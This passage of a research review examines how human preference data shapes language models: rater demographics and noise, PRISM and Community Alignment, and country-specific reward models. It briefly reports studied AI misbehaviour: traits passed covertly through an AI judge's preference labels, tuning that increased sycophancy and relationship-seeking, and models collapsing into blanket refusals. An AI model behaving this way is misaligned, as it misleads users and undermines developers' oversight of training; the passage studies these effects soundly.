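Group differences also depend on the topic. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little sign of them in advice about everyday life. They built 2,262 dilemmas from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. In one, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as frightened. A pool of 550 people provided ten judgments per dilemma, each a choice between an option that expressed the trait and one that did not.

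On average, raters chose the empathetic option at similar rates across nationality, gender and age. English, American and other raters all chose it 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose it somewhat more often, at 47%, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups.

This contradicts Ali and colleagues less directly than it seems to. All their prompts concerned gender, where one would most expect men and women to differ, while most of these dilemmas did not. Taubenfeld and colleagues also give no breakdown by politics or ethnicity, the characteristics behind the gaps in emotional awareness, and nearly all their raters were British or American. Averages can also hide differences. If men favoured the empathetic option only in disputes at work and women only in disputes at home, and the two kinds were equally common, their averages would be identical.

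Although the averages were similar, the ten raters split evenly on some dilemmas. The researchers put the same dilemmas to 25 models and told them to commit to one recommendation. When asked repeatedly about a dilemma that had split people evenly, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so a user who switched assistants would usually get the same advice.

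Models also sometimes opposed a clear majority. On the manager's dilemma, 90% of raters would hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it because "authentic vulnerability" builds trust. Some of the strongest models went against the majority in 15% to 20% of the dilemmas where at least 80% of raters agreed. A default like this can suit every demographic group about equally badly, and then changing the demographic mix of raters might not correct it.

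### Whether neutral conversations carry a country's values

Raters might also influence an assistant's opinions on subjects they never discussed. If Chileans and Americans prefer different replies to a question about cooking, a model trained on their choices could pick up other attitudes that go with those preferences. Researchers at Stanford University tested this using PRISM's unguided conversations, in which participants could talk about anything and usually chose neutral subjects.

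They took about 600 preference pairs from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each pair consisted of a participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. They used DPO to train one model per country, starting each time from the same half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They then asked all four models the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of international survey questions, and compared the answers with those of people in each country.

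The models did not take on their raters' national opinions. All four were closer to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. The American and British models each matched their own country about 0.02 better than they matched the other three, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries 0.03 and 0.02 worse. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

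We would expect this pattern of advantages even if the raters had no effect. Suppose all four models matched American and British opinion at 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.71. The American model's advantage would be 0.74 minus the average of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, or 0.02. The Chilean model's would be 0.71 minus the average of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.71, or −0.02. Comparing different models on the same country is more informative, and the British model matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the Chilean model did.

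Training produced slight differences in style. The American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks. But a classifier distinguished their writing with only 53% accuracy, and it did worse than guessing on some subsets of the text.

The experiment is too small to rule out an effect in commercial training. Six hundred pairs is less than 1% of the number Christian and colleagues needed to remove most of the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models. The American and British models remained almost identical until the last layers of the network, so the training may have changed them too little for any opinions to show. Also, the Chilean and Mexican participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, whose opinions may not be typical of their countries.

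*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI judge's preferences between meaningless texts can transmit a trait to another model. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continued lists of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, judged the results. For each list, the researchers marked as preferred the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least. They then trained the first copy on up to 30,000 such pairs. Its stated preference for cats or lions increased, and decreased when they swapped the labels. The effect was weaker for pandas.

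The judge in this experiment had the same network as the model it was training, and the researchers used the judge's exact probabilities to choose the pairs. Human raters have neither advantage, so the result gives more reason to worry about assistants that train their successors than about human raters, such as Chileans who rate recipes.

### Telling disagreement from noise

All of these comparisons assume that a rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some respondents have no opinion and answer out of politeness, while others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may do either when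 a developer asks them to choose between two replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of a real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

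Those proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, and the researchers had to infer each cause from the content. Some of the inconsistency may also have arisen because PRISM's participants rated the first replies as a set, so the same greeting could reasonably get a lower score beside three better ones. Preference training depends on how the replies rank, which can stay the same even when the scores change.

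Their most striking result uses another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a prompt. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether a majority considered it harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

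The effect looks smaller in the more detailed figures. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 is about 11%, and 18.6% is roughly the two counts combined (28). Small panels also disagree by chance on borderline prompts, so removing half the raters at random would probably have changed some verdicts too.

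The ratio can also make careful raters look inconsistent. Two prompts on self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, since one might be about warning signs and the other about methods. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 looks inconsistent, while one who gives every mention of self-harm 95 looks perfectly consistent. This would help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Removing the "inconsistent" raters may therefore discard careful judgments, along with a more permissive view of what counts as harm.

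Asking the same person to rate the same item again is a more direct test. If their view hasn't changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent, half the average squared difference between the ratings estimates the variance due to noise. Suppose different people's scores for a reply have a variance of 400, and the average squared difference between each person's two scores is 300. Noise accounts for half of 300, or 150, of the variance, and the other 250 reflects lasting differences between people.

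Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, a job of 10,000 ratings costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Rewording an item without changing its meaning tests whether the rater is responding to the phrasing. Swapping the order of two replies tests whether the rater tends to choose the first.

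None of these checks can detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean comforting and another may take it to mean practical. They could disagree every time they compare two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", yet each could pass every test of consistency. The developer has to ask them how they understood the word to find out why they disagree.

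### When one group's ratings are noisier

Removing inconsistent raters to improve data quality also changes whose preferences count if one group is less consistent than another. In the earlier pool, where 60% of raters favour the condolence that mentions faith, the trained model usually gave the secular one because some of those raters chose at random. The table adds two ways a developer might respond, again with an even reference model and β = 0.1.

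| Treatment of the ratings | Secular reply's share of choices | Trained model gives the secular reply |
|---|---|---|
| No rater chooses at random | 42% | 4% |
| Half the religious reply's supporters choose at random, and the developer keeps everyone | 54% | 83% |
| The developer removes those who choose at random | 56% | 91% |
| The developer removes them and gives the religious reply's remaining supporters double weight | 42% | 4% |

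Removing the noisy ratings makes the outcome slightly worse, because the religious reply's supporters fall from 60% of the pool to 43%. Giving the remaining supporters more weight corrects this, but only if the developer knows who they are and they want the same things as the supporters who were removed.

In PluriHarms, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and the importance of religion explained almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, although small differences could have gone unnoticed with only 97 raters in that analysis. Inconsistency was more closely related to raters' views, as those who gave lower harm scores on average tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.65). A developer who filtered out inconsistent raters could therefore keep the same mix of ages and ethnicities but lose most of the people with permissive views. Comparing the removed raters'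 choices with those of the remaining raters would reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

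## Studies of the prompts and answers put before annotators

Raters can judge only the answers in front of them, to prompts that somebody chose to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(candidate answers | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, answers)

Recruiting different raters changes the ratings, and also the prompts if the raters write their own, but it does not widen the range of candidate answers.

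### The topics people raise

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts for conversations that were unguided, about values or about disagreements. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by similarity. This produced 22 topics and left about 30% of the prompts unassigned.

The instructions strongly affected which topics people raised. In conversations about disagreement, people were more likely to bring up gender identity, abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. In those about values, they more often discussed relationships, finding a job and religion, and with no guidance they more often discussed popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the kind of conversation.

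PRISM has more opening prompts in its abortion topic (158) than in its health topic (111, or 1.4% of all opening prompts), although health was the largest group in the chat histories donated by ChatGPT users in India and Brazil. None of PRISM's 22 topics is bereavement, and the only one about death covers subjects such as the death penalty and assisted suicide.

People's backgrounds mattered less to their choice of topic than the instructions they were given. Of 44 links tested between a topic and the kind of conversation, 37 were statistically significant, compared with 73 of 638 between a topic and a personal characteristic. Part of this difference arises because some demographic groups were small, which made links harder to detect. Still, chance alone would have produced only about six significant links with personal characteristics. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and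 travel than those aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and jobs. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region. A developer who wants prompts about a particular subject would therefore do better to ask for them than to rely on a more varied panel.

### Model rankings by topic and region

Kirk and colleagues also ranked PRISM's 21 models. They imagined a group that uses one model, considers a randomly chosen rival, and switches with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the group spends using it over many rounds.

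Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among those from Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings of the top ten models.

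Regional rankings of models can also differ because prompts in each region cover different topics, even if people's preferences are the same. Suppose people everywhere prefer a certain model in 70% of comparisons about relationships and 40% of comparisons about politics. If 80% of prompts in one region concern relationships and the rest concern politics, the model wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of comparisons there. In a region with the reverse proportions, it wins 46%.

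To reduce this confounding, Kirk and colleagues based their rankings on 1,246 participants who held equal numbers of each kind of conversation. This prevents a region from looking unusual just because its participants chose more controversial conversations. It doesn't help if participants in one region discuss religion in their conversations about values and those in another discuss work.

The researchers also looked for people who asked the same thing. Fourteen participants, half of them religious, used almost identical words to ask whether God exists. In 40 cases, at least two people rated an identical reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. For example, when the reply to the question about God was just "yes", three people scored it 71, 17 and 17. Raters therefore still differ when the topic is the same, though many of the 40 cases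 were greetings, and some people may simply give higher scores in general.

When one person rated two identical replies, the scores differed by only 6 points on average. That figure probably understates the noise in people's ratings, because the two replies nearly always appeared together. Ghafouri and colleagues found much larger differences when people saw the same greeting on different occasions.

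PRISM's ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's (now LMArena), a public website where visitors enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' replies. Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models in both, using equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr did better. The prompts could explain the difference, since Chatbot Arena has more about coding and practical tasks, but so could the people or their reasons for taking part. The answers differed too, because Kirk and colleagues had told PRISM's models to keep to 50 words.

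Refusals may have contributed. PRISM's participants scored replies containing a refusal about 9 points lower than others, after allowing for length and formatting. The analysis did not control for topic, though, and refusals are presumably most common on contentious prompts, where scores may be lower anyway. Kirk and colleagues also report that when at least one model refused, people chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone choosing at random among four replies would avoid a single refusal 75% of the time.

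### What a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer

Movva and colleagues distinguish a preference dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its candidate answers differ from each other, from its *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer raters choose. For example, a dataset with only secular condolences cannot show whether raters prefer religious ones. If it has both kinds and raters choose between them at random, the preference is measurable but not expressed.

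Their method looks for these differences without a predefined list. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct the result from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit tends to make each feature correspond to a recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, and another model checks the description against 300 other pairs. None of these steps uses the raters' choices, so a developer could check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to judge the answers.

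To find the expressed preferences, the researchers fit a formula for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their length, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted numbers are α, β and γ. A positive β means that raters tend to choose the answer that shows the feature more strongly when the two are equally long, but it doesn't prove that they choose it because of the feature.

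On average, the features had about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same choices. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, they had only 30%, so they leave out much of what its raters responded to.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: PRISM, Community Alignment, Anthropic's dataset, votes from LMArena, votes on Reddit comments, and the open collections PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. For five of the datasets, they had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. LMArena's visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

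Preferences about refusals differed as well. The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
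| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |

These results don't necessarily mean that the raters disagree. The same person could want a model to discuss abortion and to refuse to help with a crime, and PRISM has many prompts of the first kind and few of the second. LMArena's results are harder to explain this way. In the examples Movva and colleagues examined, its visitors chose sexual or otherwise toxic replies over refusals. Reversing 1,000 of these choices raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46%, with no loss on other subjects. A small part of a dataset can therefore determine how a reward model handles one kind of request.

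Annotators' preferences also affect whether an assistant guesses what a user wants or asks. In Anthropic's dataset, giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 7 points, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14. Training on these choices could teach an assistant to act on its default assumption about the user instead of checking it.

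The measurable preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment also differ, although both projects asked annotators to talk about something important to them. PRISM's candidate answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether a reply recommends luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues think this is probably because PRISM took one answer from each of several models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for several different answers.

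### Asking one model for different answers

Zhang and colleagues had chosen that approach after testing how many values a set of four candidate answers covers. They used the everyday prompts from their five-country survey and the same two dimensions of values, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. When they sampled four answers independently from one model, an average of 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised survival values.

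They then had the model write all four answers at once by telling it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. Zhang and colleagues call the method *negatively correlated sampling*, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one encouraged the user to spend five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

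Independent sampling would take many more answers to get the same coverage. If each answer has the same chance q of being traditional, the chance that a set of four includes at least one traditional answer is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. This equals 15% when q is about 4%, and it would then take 23 answers to reach 60%. In practice q varies between prompts, and extra answers don't help where it is zero.

The range of answers shown to raters matters as much as the panel of raters. Suppose 40% of raters choose a traditional answer whenever they see one, and the other 60% never do. If 15% of choice sets contain such an answer, the preference appears in only 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of judgments. The table shows what happens when the developer changes the panel, the candidate answers or both.

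| Choice sets with a traditional answer | 40% of raters prefer it | 60% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% of judgments | 9% of judgments |
| 60% | 24% of judgments | 36% of judgments |

Recruiting 50% more supporters adds 3 points, while widening the range of candidate answers adds 18. A reward model could in principle still recover the 40% from the few sets that offer a real choice. But only 150 of 1,000 judgments would bear on the question, and the other 850 would train it on clarity, length or whatever else distinguished the answers.

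Zhang and colleagues then tested what models can learn from each kind of candidate set. They took PRISM's opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and gave each prompt three sets of answers: answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated independently, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated together. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed it. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models' replies with the original models'. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after SFT and DPO.

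| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

When independent answers all expressed the same values, the judge's choice between them was arbitrary and provided little useful training signal. Using 21 models hardly helped, because they all tended towards the same values. Zhang and colleagues report that win rates rose from near chance to about 70–90% across the fine-tuning methods. The secular-rational results were lower, at 55% to 70%, presumably because the original models' replies were already secular and left less room for change.

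They also tried placing ten example choices in the prompt, which usually had a smaller effect, and training with GRPO. The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the KL penalty varied with the kind of answers used. With independent answers, the models tended to collapse into refusals, and some replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger penalty, often several times the one for answers written together, which may account for part of the difference in results. The DPO comparison doesn't have this problem because, for each model and target value, the penalty was the same for all three kinds of candidate set.

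No person supplied a preference in this experiment. The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows whether a consistent preference can be learned from a set of candidates, not whether anyone holds it. The gains would probably be smaller with real raters, who are less consistent and care about several things at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one because they tested only two dimensions of values.

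Many people may also be happy with the usual answer. In the five-country survey, participants chose the default Llama reply over three prepared alternatives 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, with the other three countries in between. A developer needs varied candidate answers to find out who would prefer something else, but that doesn't mean the assistant should give unusual answers by default.

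### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset in the same five countries as their survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons, and 44% include the annotator's written reason for the choice. Annotators first judged answers to the researchers' prompts, then wrote their own prompts. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. In the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four candidate answers together, and the fourth was its default reply. In later turns, it wrote all four together. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

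The first wave of annotators, in April and May 2025, did not match the intended mix, so the researchers recruited more people from under-represented groups that autumn. (*MixDPO* (2026) gives a total of 3,196 annotators, compared with 3,603 in the later account, apparently because it used an earlier version.) The full sample is still uneven. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Many older people struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the company's auditors read their explanations in English. The Hindi conversations in the dataset therefore all come from people who know some English.

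Asking for diverse values sometimes produced answers that didn't suit the request. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user wanted. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply told them to put sustainability first and consider renting. Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the annotators who placed themselves on a left–right scale were in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on such choices could still learn to penalise environmental advice even when someone asks for it.

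The same could happen with religion. Annotators were 25 points less likely to choose an answer that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details, and this effect varied significantly with their politics. On a question about planning a trip, most people would reasonably choose the practical answer. If the reward model generalises that preference to questions about grief, it will favour secular condolences, even though the developer deliberately included spiritual answers among the candidates.

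The supplied prompts are unlikely to correct this. A Llama model wrote them, and the researchers told it to avoid several sensitive subjects, including politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably fall under the last. Annotators could mention a bereavement in their own prompts, but the prompts that ten or more people judged were the supplied ones. The dataset therefore probably can't show how people disagree about a condolence, though it can show how they disagree about a travel recommendation or a wedding toast.

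## Attempts to broaden the assumptions by choosing the data

A developer who wants an assistant to assume less about its users can recruit different annotators, train separate models for different groups, ask the public to help write the rules, or write training text that describes the desired behaviour. Researchers have tried all four, and have measured success by how often people prefer the new model, how well a reward model predicts a group's choices, or how rarely a model misbehaves. These measures are useful, but none directly captures what an assistant assumes a user wants when the user has not said.

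### What annotators are for

What makes a good panel of annotators depends on what the developers want from it. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. In *evidence*, they provide information the developers lack, either a fact (whether a dose of medicine is right) or a community's view (whether people would find a joke offensive). In *authority*, a group that represents the public makes a decision, which the developers have a reason to follow even if they disagree.

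| Role | Whom to recruit | What makes a judgment correct | What disagreement between annotators means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers do | the designers would agree with it | somebody made a mistake |
| Evidence about facts | people with the relevant knowledge | it is true | somebody made a mistake |
| Evidence about preferences | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | it matches what the community thinks | the community is divided, which is part of the answer |
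| Authority | a random, representative sample | the group reached it fairly, within reasonable limits | the group needs a fair way to settle the matter, such as a vote |

A single reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" can raise several kinds of questions. Extension suits the question of whether the reply has the tone the company wants. Estimating how many bereaved users would welcome a mention of faith requires evidence from people like them. Reasonable people disagree about whether an assistant should ever bring up religion first, and Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate there. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting judgments on each in its own way. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each set of judgments counts.

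Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a panel. If a developer recruits a representative sample and then drops everyone who often disagrees with its staff, the remaining people no longer represent the public. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that the annotators could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own standards or their community's.

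Coyne also warns about developers who say that the public or independent experts decided, while keeping most of the control themselves. The company then seems less responsible for any harm, even though it has kept its power. Under the authority role, the developer has to agree in advance to be bound, at least to some degree, and using a representative sample does not by itself bind the developer.

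### Recruiting enough people from a small group

Two of these roles call for a representative sample, and a plain random sample says little about small groups. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of the population. A random panel of 1,000 will include about 50 of its members. If each of them chooses between a secular condolence and one that mentions faith, the standard error of the share who choose faith is

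√[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the true share and n the number of people. For an even split among 50 people this is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, so a result of 50% could easily mean 36% or 64%.

The developer can instead recruit 200 people from the minority and 800 from everyone else. Recruiting four times as many people from the minority halves the standard error for that group. But the minority now makes up 20% of the panel, so an estimate for the whole population has to weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. The weights are 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for the minority and 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 for everyone else.

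| Panel of 1,000 | Minority members | Standard error for the minority | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 recruited from the minority, then weighted | 200 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The developer learns much more about the minority and loses almost nothing on the population as a whole. (The figures assume even splits in both groups and one judgment per person. Asking 50 people 20 questions each is not a substitute for asking 1,000 people, because the same person's answers tend to resemble each other.)

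Weighting can only adjust how much the recruited people count. If all 200 people recruited from a minority are young, online and fluent in English, a weight of 0.25 gives them the whole minority's share of the result but doesn't add the views of older members. Views may also differ within the minority. If a tenth of its members are over 65, even a representative sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, with a standard error of 11 points. Weights also cannot recover a preference for a reply that nobody offered, or correct careless answers.

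A good estimate of what a minority prefers also doesn't settle how the assistant should respond. Suppose 80% of the minority prefer the condolence that mentions faith, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the developer weights the minority at 5%, the pooled share who prefer it is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5%. Without the weights, the oversampled minority counts for 20%, and the pooled share is 40%. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, preference optimisation would produce a secular reply 99.9% of the time with the weights and 98% without them. Oversampling shows the developer that the minority wants something different, but the default will hardly change unless the developer also changes how training uses the answers, or has the assistant ask users what they prefer.

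### Tuning on feedback from many countries

In the largest test with real people, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether those who had supplied varied feedback liked the model trained on it. 530 of PRISM's original participants, from 52 countries, returned two years after rating the first set of models. The researchers had made new versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant. They trained one by DPO on all of PRISM's feedback pooled together. They trained another on the same feedback, but with ten learned vectors for each person placed in front of the prompt. A third approach involved no training and described the user in the prompt.

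Each participant talked to four versions side by side without knowing which was which. They did this three times on the kinds of subject PRISM had covered and once on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered.

| Version | Chosen on the first reply | Rating compared with the original (100-point scale) | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
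| Original with the user described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |
| Tuned on pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 | about 355 characters |
| Tuned on pooled feedback with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | about 355 characters |

Pooled feedback alone produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Adding the personal code raised ratings by about 1.5 points, but when participants ranked the four versions after a full conversation, the two tuned versions were statistically indistinguishable. The advantage of tuning was similar across subjects, including emotional wellbeing, which is encouraging for requests like the grieving message.

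Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on feedback from people with contradictory preferences might make a model suit each of them less well, but concluded that it did not. That is a reasonable reading of the average, but it is less clear that the diversity of the feedback helped. They did not train a version on the same amount of feedback from a narrow group, such as 1,500 young American graduates, so the gain could have come from any additional tuning on recent conversations. The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data. Some of the 530 people could have been served less well despite the average gain and, judging by the mathematics of pooling, those with unusual preferences would be the most likely to be.

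Length explains a good part of the result. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. The tuned versions wrote about 49 characters more than the original, so length alone would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or 1.25. The observed factors were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 with the personal code. The version with a description of the user wrote 44 characters fewer, which predicts a factor of 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. When the researchers controlled for length, the personally tuned version kept a significant advantage, while the pooled version lost more of its advantage. PRISM's original models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so longer replies might not gain as much in ordinary use.

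Tuning also raised the assistant's scores for sycophancy by 0.50, *relationship-seeking* by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46, on a scale from 1 to 10 scored by another language model. Relationship-seeking covers behaviour such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences. After allowing for length, an extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points from people, an extra point of sycophancy with 2.3, and an extra point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. If those links are causal, added sycophancy accounts for only about 1.1 of the roughly 7 rating points between the tuned and untuned versions, and added specificity for about 2.2.

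Recruiting 530 people again after two years is expensive, and many researchers use a language model to play the users instead. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. It put the four versions in the right order overall but predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked the person's favourite 32% of the time, or 40% when it could read the person's real conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real ones did, most of all when they talked about emotional wellbeing. A developer who used simulated annotators to broaden an assistant's assumptions about grief would be drawing on the same narrow range of views they wanted to broaden.

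### Reward models for individual countries

Another approach is to give each population its own reward model. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM's feedback from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada to adapt two existing general reward models, one from the OpenAssistant project and a larger one from the Tülu 3 family. They left out Britain and the United States, whose preferences they assumed were those of the majority.

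Their method has two steps. The first removes pairs on which the general model already agrees with the person, since these teach nothing specific to the country. The second gives less weight to pairs on which the general model strongly disagrees:

weight = min[(1 − q)/q, 1]^(1/β)

Here q is the probability that the general model assigns to the reply the person rejected, and β controls how sharply the weight falls as q rises. With β = 1, a pair with q = 0.6 has a weight of 0.67, and a pair with q = 0.9 has a weight of 0.11. The table shows how often each version predicted participants' choices, averaged over the seven countries.

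| Reward model | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs the general model got wrong | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| Trained on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Trained only on pairs where the two disagree | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Both steps, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

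The third row shows why training on the distinctive choices alone works badly. A model trained only on disagreements learns to contradict the general model, so it is wrong about the many things on which Chileans and everyone else agree.

With the OpenAssistant model, the full method gained almost 5 points over the general model, but ordinary training on all the country's data gained 3.6 points by itself. With Tülu 3, the best version gained less than half a point, and the full method did slightly worse than no country training. The general Tülu 3 model predicted the seven countries' choices nearly as well as the best country-specific OpenAssistant models. Much of what the weaker OpenAssistant model learned from Mexicans or Canadians may therefore have been what makes a reply good in any country.

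Oh and colleagues also compared the OpenAssistant versions' scores with national survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, and similarity rose from 83% to 90%. They ran this test only for countries where their method had already done best, so the average overstates how well the method works. They do not report training an assistant with the new reward models.

The weighting assumes that strong disagreement with the general model is more likely to be error or an extreme view, which is sometimes true. But if the general model rates a secular condolence far above a religious one, a Mexican participant's choice of the religious one gets almost no weight, even though this may be where Mexico's default should differ. Coyne describes the same mistake as a cause of *majoritarian collapse*, in which a process meant to represent a population treats its minorities as noise. Oh and colleagues caution that disagreement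 with a reward model is only a convenient proxy for cultural difference, that national averages hide minorities, and that PRISM's English conversations may not reflect what people want in Spanish or Hebrew.

### Public input to written principles

A developer can also ask people about the rules an assistant follows. A written rule can apply to many replies that no rater will see, and outsiders can read it and object. In an early attempt, Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public, instead of staff, chose the principles that a language model applied to candidate answers. Coyne classes this as a likely mixture of authority and evidence, since the model extends the judgment of the public's representatives rather than the designers'.

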